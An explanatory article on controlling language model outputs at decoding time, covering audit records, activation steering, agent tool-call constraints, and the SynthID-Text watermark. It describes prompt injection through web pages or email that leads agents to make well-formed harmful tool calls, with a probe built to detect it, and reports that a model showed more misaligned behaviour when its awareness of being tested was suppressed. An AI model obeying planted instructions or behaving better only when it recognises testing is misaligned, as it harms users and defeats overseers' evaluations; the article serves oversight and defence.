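An auditor can read a word list or grammar and check a stored answer against it without running the model. If the operator also saves the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step, the auditor can see where the mask forced the model to write something it would otherwise have been unlikely to write. A value filter can record its threshold, its rejections and each use of the fallback.

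For steering, the operator can record the vector, layer, positions and strength, but the auditor can't tell from these what the vector does without running the same prompts with and without it. Saving the hidden states helps, but they take up space. At two bytes per number, a 500-token answer from the example model needs 4 megabytes for one layer and 131 megabytes for all 32.

The record must cover individual requests, because the plug-in by Ko and colleagues lets each request override the configured vector and strength. An operator who offers the model to others should block these overrides, or a customer could switch the control off.

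### Agents need control in three places

An agent writes hidden reasoning, visible text and tool calls, and a method suited to one can harm another. A politeness steering vector applied to every token also affects the reasoning and the arguments of a database query. EasySteer can restrict steering to particular tokens, positions or stages of generation, so an operator can leave tool calls unsteered.

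Tool calls are the best use for format control. OpenAI lets developers forbid tool calls, leave the decision to the model, or force a call to a named function. A schema specifies which arguments the call takes, but it doesn't guarantee that their values are correct.

A grammar also doesn't help when the agent follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, because the resulting call may be perfectly formed. Ko and colleagues demonstrate a probe for this case. Before the model acts, the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability that the next action will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output. The program then passes or flags the step. The probe changes nothing inside the model, so a false alarm causes a check or a delay rather than a distorted answer. They report no accuracy figures for the demonstration.

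With agents, a best-of-N program has to choose among the proposed calls before carrying any of them out, because running them all could, for example, book eight trips instead of one. The score therefore can't depend on the results of the calls.

Hidden reasoning is the hardest part for API customers to control, because Microsoft ruled out logit bias for the models that produce it. Operators with their own server can write a processor that detects the end-of-reasoning marker and applies different rules before and after it. vLLM gives processors the necessary token history. Vitenko's tests showed that such rules still control only the words.

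### What developers have put to use

The clearest large-scale use of a decoding-time method is text watermarking, which marks a model's output so that software can recognize it later. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, runs in the Gemini service. For each new token, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a mark of 0 or 1 for every entry in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, the program draws two tokens from the model's probabilities and keeps the one marked 1, or picks one at random if their marks are equal.

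In the running example, suppose the key marks "adult" and "apple" with 1. The probability of "adult" then rises from 0.206 to 0.364, and that of "expert" falls from 0.560 to 0.429. The marks change with the context, and each token's probability, averaged over all possible marks, equals its original probability. A detector with the key counts the ones and zeros in a text. Watermarked text contains more ones than ordinary text, which should contain about as many ones as zeros.

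Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This shows that a company can change the sampling rule for a very large service without a noticeable loss of quality, although watermarking is easier than control because it does not need to favour any particular meaning. The watermark is weaker in short factual answers, where the model has few words to choose from, and thorough rewriting can remove it.

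Developers have used activation steering to examine models before release. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported suppressing internal representations linked to the model's awareness of being tested. Misaligned behaviour became more frequent in some of the tests, which suggests the model had behaved better partly because it recognized the tests. Steering is useful here because telling the model to ignore the possibility of a test would draw attention to it. Auditors can also accept some damage to the text that customers would not. They need to compare the results with those from random vectors of similar strength, since any strong disturbance might change behaviour.

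There is much less evidence that ordinary products use steering. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with an amplified internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but only as a brief demonstration. Ko and colleagues provide steering as an example script. Xu and colleagues call their tool production-ready on the basis of benchmarks, not a live service. These tools show that an operator could serve a steered model at a reasonable speed, but they are not evidence that any commercial product relies on one.
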